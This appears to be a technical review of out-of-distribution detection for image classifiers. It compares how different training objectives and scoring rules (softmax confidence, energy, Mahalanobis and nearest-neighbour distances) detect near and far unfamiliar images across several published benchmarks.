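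The MAE result could be valuable because this masked model was trained on the same images as the supervised models it is compared with, without the extra labelled stage that probably helped BEiT in MOODv2. But the results appear only in plots, and the discussion covers the four transformers as a group. The transformers also differ in much more than their pretraining objective, so even exact MSP and energy figures would allow only a rough comparison.

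### Four losses that use labels

Genç and colleagues changed only the loss, its settings and, where necessary, the output layer. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with five runs for each combination. All four losses use labels. The three besides cross-entropy work as follows:

- Prototype loss learns one point in feature space for each class and applies a softmax to the negative distances from an image to those points. An extra term pulls images towards their own class's point.
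- Triplet loss takes an image a, another image p of the same class and an image n of a different class. It equals max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1), where D is the squared distance, so it is zero once n is farther away than p by a margin of at least 1.
- Average-precision (AP) loss ranks images by their score for each class and penalises images of other classes that rank above images of that class.

The table gives the average of the five runs. Near and far are AUROC in percent.

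| ID dataset | Loss | Accuracy | Near | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 | 90.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 | 91.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | AP | 94.93 | 88.80 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 | 80.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 | 76.95 | 80.50 |
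| CIFAR-100 | AP | 77.21 | 79.32 | 77.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | AP | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

On CIFAR-10, triplet and AP loss detect OOD images best, but all four losses are within one point of each other on near-OOD images and within 1.4 points on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy is best on both kinds of OOD image. Triplet loss does much worse there, but its accuracy is also 18.5 points lower, so the model probably detects OOD images poorly because it didn't learn the classes well. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets become harder to find as the number of classes grows.

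Prototype loss offers a more informative comparison because its accuracy on ImageNet-200 is only 0.6 points below that of cross-entropy. It is still 2.8 points worse at detecting near-OOD images, far more than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.2.

However, the scoring rule varied with the loss. Triplet loss used a distance score. Cross-entropy and AP loss used entropy on all three datasets, while prototype loss used entropy on CIFAR-10 and MSP on the other two.

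Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results for cross-entropy with MSP, also on a ResNet-18, allow a rough check. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy keeps most of its near-OOD lead over prototype loss when both use MSP (83.34% against 80.78%). On CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, cross-entropy led by 0.6 points with entropy as the score, but with MSP it scores 77.76%, two points below prototype loss. The networks come from separate experiments and the far-OOD results vary by about a point between runs, but these results suggest that the choice of score could determine which loss performs better.

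These results support cross-entropy as a sensible default among losses that use labels. They don't show how it compares with contrastive learning or masked image modelling, and Genç and colleagues didn't test the energy score. Krumpl and colleagues scored contrastive encoders with both MSP and energy, so publishing the numbers behind their scatter plots would supply some of the missing evidence. A full comparison would also need masked image models trained on the same images, the same training recipe for every head, and several runs of each objective.

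## Distance scores and what they show about the encoder

When a classifier is too confident about unfamiliar images, the fault may lie in the encoder or the head. The encoder may give those images the same features as familiar ones, in which case no score computed from the features can tell them apart. Or the features may differ, but the head doesn't turn the difference into lower confidence. Distance scores help distinguish these cases because they compare features without using the head.

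A distance score shows more about the encoder when it succeeds than when it fails. If it separates ID from OOD images where MSP doesn't, the encoder has kept the difference between them. If it fails too, the encoder may still have kept the difference in a form that this particular distance doesn't detect.

### Nearest neighbours, prototypes and Mahalanobis distance

Let z be the features of a test image, zᵢ those of training image i, and μ_c the average features of class c. A large distance from z to the zᵢ or the μ_c suggests that the test image is OOD.

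- nearest neighbour: minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖
- prototype: min_c ‖z − μ_c‖
- Mahalanobis: min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class means, and all classes share it. A label-free version, like the one in SSD, uses a single mean and covariance for all the training images.

Suppose a class has four training images with the features (2, 4), (10, 4), (6, 3) and (6, 5). Their mean is (6, 4), and their variance is 8 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The scores disagree about which of two new images looks more familiar:

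| Distance | Image A, at (9, 4) | Image B, at (7, 6) | More familiar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.0 | 1.4 | A |
| Nearest neighbour, all vectors scaled to length one | 0.038 | 0.014 | B |
| Prototype | 3.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Mahalanobis | 1.1 | 8.1 | A |

Image B is closer to the mean, but it differs from it vertically, and the class hardly varies in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance therefore counts a squared vertical difference 16 times as heavily as a squared horizontal one.

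Prototypes are much cheaper than nearest neighbours. On ImageNet-1K, they need 1,000 comparisons per test image instead of about 1.2 million.

### Frozen encoders on OODDB

Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built the OODDB benchmark to test such scores on frozen encoders. It randomly splits a dataset's classes into an ID half and an OOD half, so the two halves differ in content but not in style. The five datasets show textures, aerial views, scenes, car models and everyday objects. Most of their classes are not in ImageNet-1K, so the benchmark tests how well an encoder's features carry over to new classes.

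The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the five datasets. For SimCLR, SupCon and CSI, it shows the best result from either nearest neighbours or prototypes.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Raw features | Features scaled to length one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | ImageNet-1K | 53.3 | – |
| SupCon | ImageNet-1K | 59.2 | – |
| CSI | ImageNet-1K | 64.3 | – |
| Supervised ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 63.2 | 70.5 |
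| Supervised ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1K | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| DINO ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 73.0 | – |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | LVD-142M | 79.8 | – |

Cappio Borlino and colleagues describe DINO's result as a significant leap over supervised and contrastive pretraining. Its lead over supervised pretraining depends heavily on how the features are scaled. DINO leads the supervised network of the same architecture by almost ten points with raw features, but by only 2.5 points when the supervised features are scaled to length one. Its lead over the scaled ResNet-101 is one point.

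SimCLR is barely better than guessing at detecting out-of-distribution images, but its features may still contain the necessary information. Sehwag and colleagues found with SSD that the Mahalanobis distance suits SimCLR's features better than the Euclidean distance, but OODDB applies the Mahalanobis distance only to supervised encoders.

DINOv2 did best, but it used a larger network and far more training images than DINO, so the objective alone doesn't explain its lead. But size and data alone don't guarantee a good result either. A supervised ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached only 70.7%, even with scaled features, and BiT, a supervised convolutional network with more weights than the ViT-L, reached 76.7%.

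With prototypes instead of nearest neighbours, DINOv2 still reached 79.0%, which suggests its features form compact clusters even for classes whose labels it never saw in training. Using ten cluster centres per class raised this to 81.5%.

### Why the length of the features matters

The Euclidean distance between two feature vectors z and w mixes a difference in length with a difference in direction:

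‖z − w‖² = (‖z‖ − ‖w‖)² + 2‖z‖‖w‖(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 10 and 16 are 6 apart. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 are only 4.5 apart, although their directions differ. Scaling every vector to length one leaves only the angle.

Cappio Borlino and colleagues argue that scaling helps supervised encoders because feature norms grow under cross-entropy, which makes the norms misleading in a distance score. They argue that contrastive losses don't reward large norms, and scaling brought no comparable gain for their contrastive encoders when the ID and OOD classes came from the same dataset.

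The nearest-neighbour detector that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022 always scales features to length one. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein applied the same scaling to the Mahalanobis distance. They tested 44 public ImageNet models and found that much of the distance's unreliability comes from feature norms.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes. In high dimensions, this implies that the feature vectors of a class have nearly the same length, close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²). Real feature lengths vary much more, both within and between classes.

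Feature length alone can determine whether the detector accepts an image. Müller and Hein changed only the length of a SwinV2 transformer's features for OOD images from NINCO. Doubling the length made the detector reject all of these images, and halving it made the detector accept them all. The detector also accepted a vector of zeros as in-distribution.

By the formula, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean equals the number of feature dimensions, which is 1,024 for this network. The distance threshold therefore has to be large, and a vector of zeros passes if its distance to any one of the 1,000 class means is below the threshold.

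This also explains some failures on images that should be easy to detect, such as plain colours and simple noise patterns, which often produce short feature vectors. On a CLIP-pretrained transformer, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 14 of 17 tests with such images, where failing a test means wrongly accepting at least 10% of its images. It failed none of the tests when the features were scaled.

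Scaling lowered the Mahalanobis distance's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across the 44 models and five OOD sets. It helped 41 of the models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the AugReg recipe, and their feature lengths already varied little.

One of the largest gains was for a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon, a contrastive method, where scaling cut FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%. Feature length can therefore still hurt detection after contrastive training. The contrastive loss doesn't constrain the length of the encoder's features, and the Mahalanobis distance can be more sensitive to length than a nearest-neighbour distance.

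The SupCon result also shows that a failed distance score is weak evidence about an encoder. An FPR95 of 95.5% is no better than chance, but the same network reached 54.0% with MSP and 47.3% with energy, so its features clearly contained information that distinguishes ID from OOD images.

Feature length may also have hidden a benefit of labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that adding a labelled training stage to CLIP hardly changed its Mahalanobis results on NINCO. When Müller and Hein scaled the features of a similar CLIP model that had gone through this stage, its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 57.2% to 35.8%. The labels may have improved the features without improving the results from unscaled distances. If so, the CLIP results are no longer a reason to doubt that extra labels gave BEiT its Mahalanobis lead over MoCo v3 in MOODv2.

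Scaling to length one may not be best for every encoder. Janiak and colleagues instead divide each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β. A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, a β of 1 scales them to length one, and a β of 0.5 turns lengths of 4 and 16 into 2 and 4. They choose β from the geometry of the ID features, without using OOD images, and this usually worked better than a fixed β.

### Features and logits of the same network

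Comparing a distance score with MSP on the same network shows how much of the encoder's information the confidence score misses. Over the 44 models, average FPR95 was 52.7% with MSP, 53.0% with energy and 34.9% with the scaled Mahalanobis distance. Besides bypassing the head, the distance score has the advantage of using statistics of the training features, which MSP does not use. Still, those statistics could not help if the encoder had erased the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

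The same results include models with and without masked pretraining. ConvNeXt learns only from labels, while ConvNeXt V2, a revised version, starts from masked-autoencoder pretraining. Both come with and without training on ImageNet-21k labels. The table gives average FPR95 for the base-size models, where lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet-21k labels | MSP | Energy | Scaled Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
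| ConvNeXt | no | 61.4 | 90.9 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | no | 58.8 | 70.8 | 37.5 |
| ConvNeXt | yes | 41.7 | 40.1 | 24.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | yes | 36.5 | 27.2 | 21.0 |

The masked version did better in every column, with or without the extra labels. Its advantage with the distance score suggests that some of the improvement is in the features. Its advantage with energy is much larger (20 and 13 points, compared with 7 and 3 for distance), so much of the energy gain probably comes from the logits. ConvNeXt V2 also changed the architecture, and its training recipe may differ in other ways, so masking isn't necessarily the cause.

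The extra labels made a bigger difference than the change of version. They lowered FPR95 by 17 to 22 points with the distance score or MSP, and by more than 40 points with the energy score.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives results for DINOv2 with and without the head. The ID dataset is ImageNet-1K, and the OOD images come from iNaturalist, SUN (a collection of scenes), Places and Textures.

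| Score on DINOv2 | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 87.31 | 48.13 |
| Energy | 82.07 | 52.29 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.18 | 28.34 |

All three rows list the same classification accuracy, 86.01%, so they presumably describe the same network. If so, DINOv2's features separate these images considerably better than its confidence scores do. The gap is widest for energy on Places, with an AUROC of 74.49% against 88.21% for nearest neighbours. Places and Textures contain ID objects, so none of these scores can be perfect on those datasets.

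### Frozen or fine-tuned features

Fine-tuning helped on OODDB when the training and test images came from the same dataset. DINOv2's average AUROC rose from 79.8% with frozen features to 88.6%. Fine-tuning also narrowed the differences between encoders. Larger pretraining datasets raised the best AUROC by up to 10 points with frozen encoders, but by less than 6 after fine-tuning.

The results were mixed when the style of the images changed. In one test, the ID training images came from five visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, and the test images came from a sixth. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but also raised its FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved most of the ID and OOD scores further apart but made their ranges more alike. The detector therefore needed a looser threshold to accept 95% of the ID images.

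They also averaged the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned networks, a method called WiSE-FT. This raised AUROC to 78.6% in the changed-style test and to 89.1% when the style stayed the same. Fine-tuning had evidently removed something useful from DINOv2. However, averaging made the results worse for smaller encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

With ImageNet-1K as ID and far-OOD test images, the frozen DINOv2 did better than any fine-tuned version. Its AUROC with prototypes was 92.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best score after fine-tuning, and its FPR95 was 31.6%, compared with 41.6%. Fine-tuning BiT raised its best AUROC from 87.3% to 88.6% but slightly worsened its FPR95, from 48.4% to 49.7%.

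A second group reached a similar conclusion with a smaller DINOv2 model. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 92.67% for frozen features on the same four OOD sets, and worse results on three of them after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper attributes the decline to the large number of classes, which makes the boundaries between ID and OOD images harder to learn from limited data.

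Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a thousand classes can be harmful when done the usual way, but the same paper found a form of fine-tuning that helps. It uses MixUp with blending weights adapted to each class, and a penalty that stops feature norms from growing. This lowered average FPR95 from 29.27% with frozen features to 23.85%. Without the penalty, it rose to 30.43%. Adding separate final layers for different groups of classes reduced it to 17.01%.

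### Conflicting results for DINOv2

These good results clash with MOODv2, where DINOv2's AUROC on ImageNet was only about 62% even with the Mahalanobis distance. Two of the OOD sets are the same in both papers, which allows a direct comparison of AUROC:

| Source and score | iNaturalist | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, MSP | 62.13 | 47.49 |
| Li and colleagues, Mahalanobis | 63.14 | 68.58 |
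| *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, MSP | 94.76 | 85.81 |
| *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, nearest neighbour | 97.65 | 92.66 |

The choice of test sets can't explain this. On iNaturalist alone, the distance-score results differ by 34 points. Li and colleagues also removed four texture categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, which should have made their version of Textures easier.

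The choice of distance might explain part of the difference. MOODv2 used the Mahalanobis distance without scaling the features, and the SupCon network shows how poorly that distance can perform without scaling. Müller and Hein tested 44 models but no DINO encoder, so it isn't known how much scaling would have helped. But MSP also differs by more than 30 points on both test sets, and scaling the features for the distance score doesn't affect MSP.

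A badly matched head would explain the poor MSP and energy results in MOODv2, but not the Mahalanobis result, because the Mahalanobis score doesn't use the head. A single cause for all of these results would have to affect the features.

One possible explanation is that the papers used different weights. Li and colleagues list ImageNet-21k as the pretraining data, but the public DINOv2 was pretrained on a different dataset. They also describe the encoder as a ViT-B/16, which uses 16-pixel patches, while the base-size DINOv2 in the other paper is a ViT-B/14, which uses 14-pixel patches. Fine-tuning alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the fine-tuned DINOv2 on the far-OOD benchmark still reached 90.4% with its best score.

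Preprocessing errors are another possible explanation. An encoder needs pixel values on the scale used in its training, and the wrong scale or image size would degrade every score. Nothing published shows that this happened, and the encoder's near-perfect Mahalanobis result on CIFAR-10 shows that its features in MOODv2 carried some information.

The cause of MOODv2's low figures is unknown. Measuring the checkpoint's ImageNet accuracy would be a quick check for a loading or preprocessing fault, and scoring the same checkpoint by nearest neighbours would test whether the choice of distance contributed. The low figures are weak evidence against self-distillation, because two other groups got an AUROC above 92% with frozen DINOv2 encoders of different sizes.

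### Newer self-distilled encoders

In 2026, Barkley and colleagues tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They kept the encoders frozen and used the Mahalanobis distance without class labels, so the detector had only the ID images to work from. They also tested ReSCOPED, a detector that trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether an image's features look typical of their surroundings. The ID dataset is ImageNet-200, and the table gives AUROC in percent.

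| DINOv3 encoder | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | NINCO, Mahalanobis | Mean, Mahalanobis | Mean, ReSCOPED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 71.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| ViT-B | 79.5 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-L | 86.5 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

A ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet-200 labels reaches 83.3% on the same two test sets with MSP. The smallest DINOv3 model scores far lower, and the largest scores five points higher. A large enough self-distilled encoder can therefore do better than a small supervised classifier without using any ID labels, but self-distillation doesn't guarantee good near-OOD features. Some of the largest model's advantage may come from OOD classes in DINOv3's training images, as with DINOv2.

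On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the large encoder with ReSCOPED reached 94.3%. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* had reached 95.53% with a Mahalanobis distance that uses labels, so good results on that pair may no longer require fine-tuning.

The choice of detector also mattered less as the encoder grew. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two detectors was 9.3 points for the small encoder, 3.7 for the medium one and 0.5 for the large one. A poor result with a small encoder may therefore be partly due to the detector. The large encoder also did well with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses no class information here, so self-distilled features aren't inherently unsuited to that distance. None of these results involve a classification head, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to MSP or energy.

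## Why near and far inputs respond differently

A leopard and a house number are both OOD for a classifier of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but a detector needs different information to reject them. The leopard is near-OOD because it has fur, four legs and a catlike face, much like the images in CIFAR-10's cat class. Only finer details, such as the rosettes on its coat, distinguish it from a cat. The house number is far-OOD. It has flat colours, sharp strokes and no fur, sky or road, so simple colour and edge statistics would be enough to reject it.

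### What each objective tends to keep

Cross-entropy rewards features that separate the ten classes. Coat patterns help little because cats have many different ones, so a network can discard the rosettes without raising its training loss. Its late layers can also discard the simple statistics of the house number that its early layers respond to, and what remains may resemble a known class. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows the house numbers that a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 ranked as most familiar. Several are wiggly digits that look like worms, one of the 100 classes.

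Contrastive training with crops and colour changes should better preserve the rosettes. They appear in most crops of the coat and survive a change of colour, so they help match two views of the same photograph. The crops and colour changes alter the coat's exact colour and the animal's size in the picture, so the encoder learns to ignore them. For the house number, the encoder would tend to lose the colours but keep the strokes and the flat background.

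Masked prediction should preserve both kinds of information. To fill in a hidden patch of coat, the network has to continue the rosettes, and if it predicts pixels, it also has to match the colour and lighting. But this loss doesn't push leopards and cats into separate groups, so the rosettes may account for only a small part of the variation in the features. These are expectations based on the losses, and fine-tuning on labels can change what an encoder keeps.

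*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) illustrates the loss of detail with points in two dimensions. The two classes differ only along the first dimension, so a network can classify them perfectly while ignoring the second, which is needed to recognise the OOD points. When the network was trained on labels alone, a density score on its features reached an AUROC of 67%. Adding a contrastive loss raised it to 100%.

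Their comparison of published detectors also supports the idea that simple statistics are enough only for far-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, GRAM, which uses activation statistics, scored 99.5%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, GRAM scored 67.9% and MSP scored 77.1%.

### Contrastive training and confusable classes

Winkens and colleagues treat near and far as a matter of degree, which they measure with the confusion log probability (CLP). They train five ResNet-34 classifiers on the ID and OOD datasets together, with labels for both, and average the five networks' probabilities. For a set D of OOD test images,

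CLP(D) = log [(1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{k∈ID} p̄ₖ(x)]

where p̄ₖ(x) is the average probability of class k. The inner sum is the probability that the five networks together give to the ID classes. With CIFAR-10 as ID, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, which corresponds to a probability of 14.5%. Oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, or 0.5%, and every SVHN digit is below −7.6, or 0.05%. Since these classifiers train on the OOD classes too, a high CLP means that two classes are hard to tell apart even with labels for both.

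The measure is less suited to comparing different ID datasets. On average, the ensemble gave CIFAR-100 images a total probability of about 9% across the CIFAR-10 classes, but gave CIFAR-10 images only 1.5% across the CIFAR-100 classes. Detection is nevertheless much easier with CIFAR-10 as ID, when by this measure it should be harder. This is probably because an unfamiliar image has only ten classes it could resemble.

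For the detection experiments, Winkens and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 of three times the usual width. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's, then for 100 or 200 more with that loss and cross-entropy combined. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and scored each image by its highest density under any of these distributions, without using the logits. They also used label smoothing to make each class's features cluster more tightly. The table gives AUROC in percent. The CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 pair is mixed because some CIFAR-100 classes are similar to those of CIFAR-10 and others are not.

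| Training and score | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 (near) | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (mixed) | CIFAR-10 / SVHN (far) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, density | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| With label smoothing, density | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| With contrastive loss, density | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| With both, density | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| MSP baseline | 77.1 | 86.4 | 89.9 |

Winkens and colleagues conclude that contrastive training helps most on near-OOD images. The table's gains in AUROC points fit this conclusion, since adding the contrastive loss alone raised the score by 8.2 points on the near pair and 2.1 on the far pair. But the far pair had little room to improve, and the contrastive loss closed 64% of its remaining gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% for the near pair.

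The conclusion looks even weaker when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, because some far-OOD sets were hard to detect at first. Adding label smoothing and the contrastive loss together raised AUROC by 14 points on CIFAR-10, but by 30 on Places365 (from 51.8% to 82.0%) and 46 on Gaussian noise (from 53.9% to 99.9%). On SVHN, AUROC rose by only 8 points.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Compared with MSP, the full method gained 9.6 points on the far pair and only 1.2 on the near one. This comparison is rough because the MSP figures seem to come from other researchers' smaller networks, but it suggests that much of the near-OOD gain came from improving a density score that had worked badly on ordinary features.

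Individual mistakes also suggest that the closest classes remained a problem. Winkens and colleagues ranked OOD images against the ID test images, from 0% for the most familiar to 100% for the least. The baseline classified an image of a forest as a frog and ranked it at 0%. Contrastive training raised the forest's rank to 86% and a willow tree's from 0% to 75%. A pickup truck that the baseline classified as a truck stayed at 0%, as did a cow that it classified as a dog.

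Two further tests with CIFAR-100 as ID show that near-OOD detection needs more than the contrastive loss. Increasing the cross-entropy weight from 0.1 to 100 raised the near-OOD AUROC from 72.1% to 78.6%, but changed the results on SVHN and Places365 by less than a point. Widening the network to four times the standard size raised the near-OOD AUROC from 74.2% to 78.9%, while the SVHN result fell slightly. Labels and capacity evidently mattered more for telling similar classes apart than for rejecting digits (SVHN) or scenes (Places365).

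### Large pretrained transformers

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested whether large-scale pretraining supplies the missing detail. It fine-tuned several networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set. All the networks except DINO were pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels. One of them, MLP-Mixer, processes image patches without a transformer's attention layers.

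| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 |
| BiT, ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective. Both models have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but one was pretrained with labels and the other by self-distillation (DINO). Supervised pretraining leads by 7.6 points with MSP and 4.3 with the Mahalanobis distance. So DINO's features were worse for this near-OOD test, and its softmax confidence was worse by a wider margin.

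The pretraining data may explain part of that lead. The paper describes DINO as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Cappio Borlino and colleagues list its data as ImageNet-1K, which has about a tenth as many images. ImageNet-21k's labels also cover many CIFAR-10 classes, which gives supervised pretraining a further advantage. Architecture matters just as much. The wide BiT had the same kind of labels as the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and was slightly more accurate, yet its MSP result was 8.2 points lower.

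The paper also tested far-OOD images, using a larger supervised model that combines a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16. The ID dataset is again CIFAR-100.

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.13 | 96.23 |
| Places365 | 88.37 | 93.95 |
| Textures | 96.28 | 99.03 |
| SVHN | 97.15 | 97.80 |

MSP nearly matches the distance score on SVHN but trails it by four points on CIFAR-10. The largest gap is on Places365, which is nominally far-OOD but harder to detect than CIFAR-10 with either score. This is probably because Places365 overlaps with CIFAR-100, as both include forests, for example. Places365 is therefore a poor example of far-OOD images when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset.

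Some near-OOD mistakes are also hard to avoid. CIFAR-10's automobile class includes vans, which resemble the buses in CIFAR-100, and a few CIFAR-10 images have the wrong label. One person separated the two datasets by eye in three sessions and reached an AUROC of about 96%, the same as the best transformer.

Two other experiments in the paper show that MSP does not use all the near-OOD information that the encoder has kept. In one, the researchers trained a new linear head on the combined model's features, with one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 class added to the CIFAR-100 training set. AUROC rose from 92.1% with MSP to 98.7% with the new head, using the same encoder.

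The second experiment used CLIP without fine-tuning. When CLIP compared images only with the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC was 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and 93.1% on SVHN. Adding the names of the OOD classes raised these figures to 94.7% and 99.7%. CLIP's image features contained most of the information needed to recognise the near-OOD CIFAR-10 images, but comparing those features with the ID names alone left much of that information unused.

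For masked prediction, the paper's evidence comes from bacterial DNA. A classifier learned to recognise ten groups of bacteria, and the OOD sequences came from groups discovered later. A transformer pretrained to fill in hidden letters of DNA reached an AUROC of 73.5% with MSP and 77.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 65.8% and 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Masked pretraining can therefore accompany better near-OOD confidence scores without a large labelled training stage, but the change of architecture may account for some or all of the gain.

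### Varying the distance from the ID data

Fixed test sets differ in many ways besides their distance from the ID data. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance of Self-Supervised Learning in a Controllable Environment* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2020) varied this distance gradually by blending each ID image with an OOD image, as in MixUp, and increasing the OOD share, with 10,000 blends at each step. The ID images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the OOD images came from SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN or the other CIFAR dataset.

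The networks were WideResNets. Some trained with cross-entropy alone, and others with an added loss from SimCLR or BYOL, a self-distillation method that uses only matching views:

L = L_class + αL_self

All the networks used SimCLR's augmentations except cropping, so the cross-entropy networks saw the same altered images as the others. The added losses also raised accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 76.2% to 77.0% with SimCLR and to 78.4% with BYOL.

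Park and colleagues plot AUROC against the OOD share. AUROC rises as the share grows, and it rises earlier and more steeply for networks with an added self-supervised loss. The difference between networks with and without this loss is small with MSP, however, but considerable with ODIN, a score that raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters the input before computing MSP. The self-supervised losses therefore changed the networks in a way that plain softmax confidence mostly does not reflect.

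Park and colleagues found that the benefit tended to be clearest for blends close to the ID images, and they take this as support for Winkens and colleagues' claim about near-OOD images. But a photograph of a dog with a faint house number over it still shows a dog, so by the definition used for OOD detection it is a damaged ID image. Recognising the damage is a different task from recognising an unknown species. Park and colleagues themselves call the link between the blending ratio and distance debatable.

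They also ran a cleaner version of the test with points in two dimensions. The ID points formed two classes, and the OOD points lay on a circle whose radius grew in 50 steps to 5.9 times that of the ID data. AUROC rose as the circle grew when they used the Mahalanobis distance, but not when they used cross-entropy training and MSP. This fits the proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data. Greater distance alone therefore doesn't make an input easier to reject using softmax confidence.

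### Where the ranking of objectives changes

The ranking of training objectives changes most clearly between near and far images when detection uses distance scores. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, Keshtmand and colleagues found MoCo slightly ahead of cross-entropy on SVHN (far) but nine points behind on CIFAR-100 (near). They also found that contrastive features vary strongly in several directions, which can help or harm detection depending on the score.

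Li and colleagues' results for MOOD show a similar reversal. With CIFAR-100 as ID, their masked model without ImageNet-21k labels was ten points behind the supervised model on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set. On the other two OOD sets, both far-OOD, it was nine points ahead on average (about 92.6% against 83.3%, calculated from the three-set averages and the CIFAR-10 results). With CIFAR-10 as ID, it was behind on the near-OOD set and almost level on the others.

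In these comparisons, pretraining without labels did relatively worse on near-OOD images. This may be because labels help separate similar classes, while unlabelled training mainly preserves information about general appearance. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) also reports that nearest-neighbour detection on contrastive features usually worked better when the training used ID labels.

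In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, the interaction between network and OOD category explains only about 3% of the variance in AUROC, which suggests that such reversals are not typical. Part of that 3% may not reflect a change in the networks' order, because the networks differ less from one another on near-OOD images than on extreme or synthetic ones. But the figure pools all the detectors, and few of the networks are contrastive or self-distilled, so the study could have missed a reversal limited to a few objectives or scores.

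For MSP, the evidence is much weaker. In the experiments by Tack and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as ID, SupCon with MSP beat cross-entropy on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, though by more on SVHN. DINO's 7.6-point disadvantage with MSP comes from a near-OOD test with no matching far-OOD result. The large lead for masked models in MOODv2 comes mostly from far-OOD sets, and those models had almost certainly learned from ImageNet-21k labels. Combining these results into one ranking would mix different networks, labels and ID datasets.

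There is even less evidence for entropy and energy. Genç and colleagues report near and far results with entropy, but only for losses that use labels. Krumpl and colleagues plot MSP and energy results averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Separate near and far averages would show whether the reversal seen with distance scores also occurs with MSP and energy, but they would not answer this for masked models.
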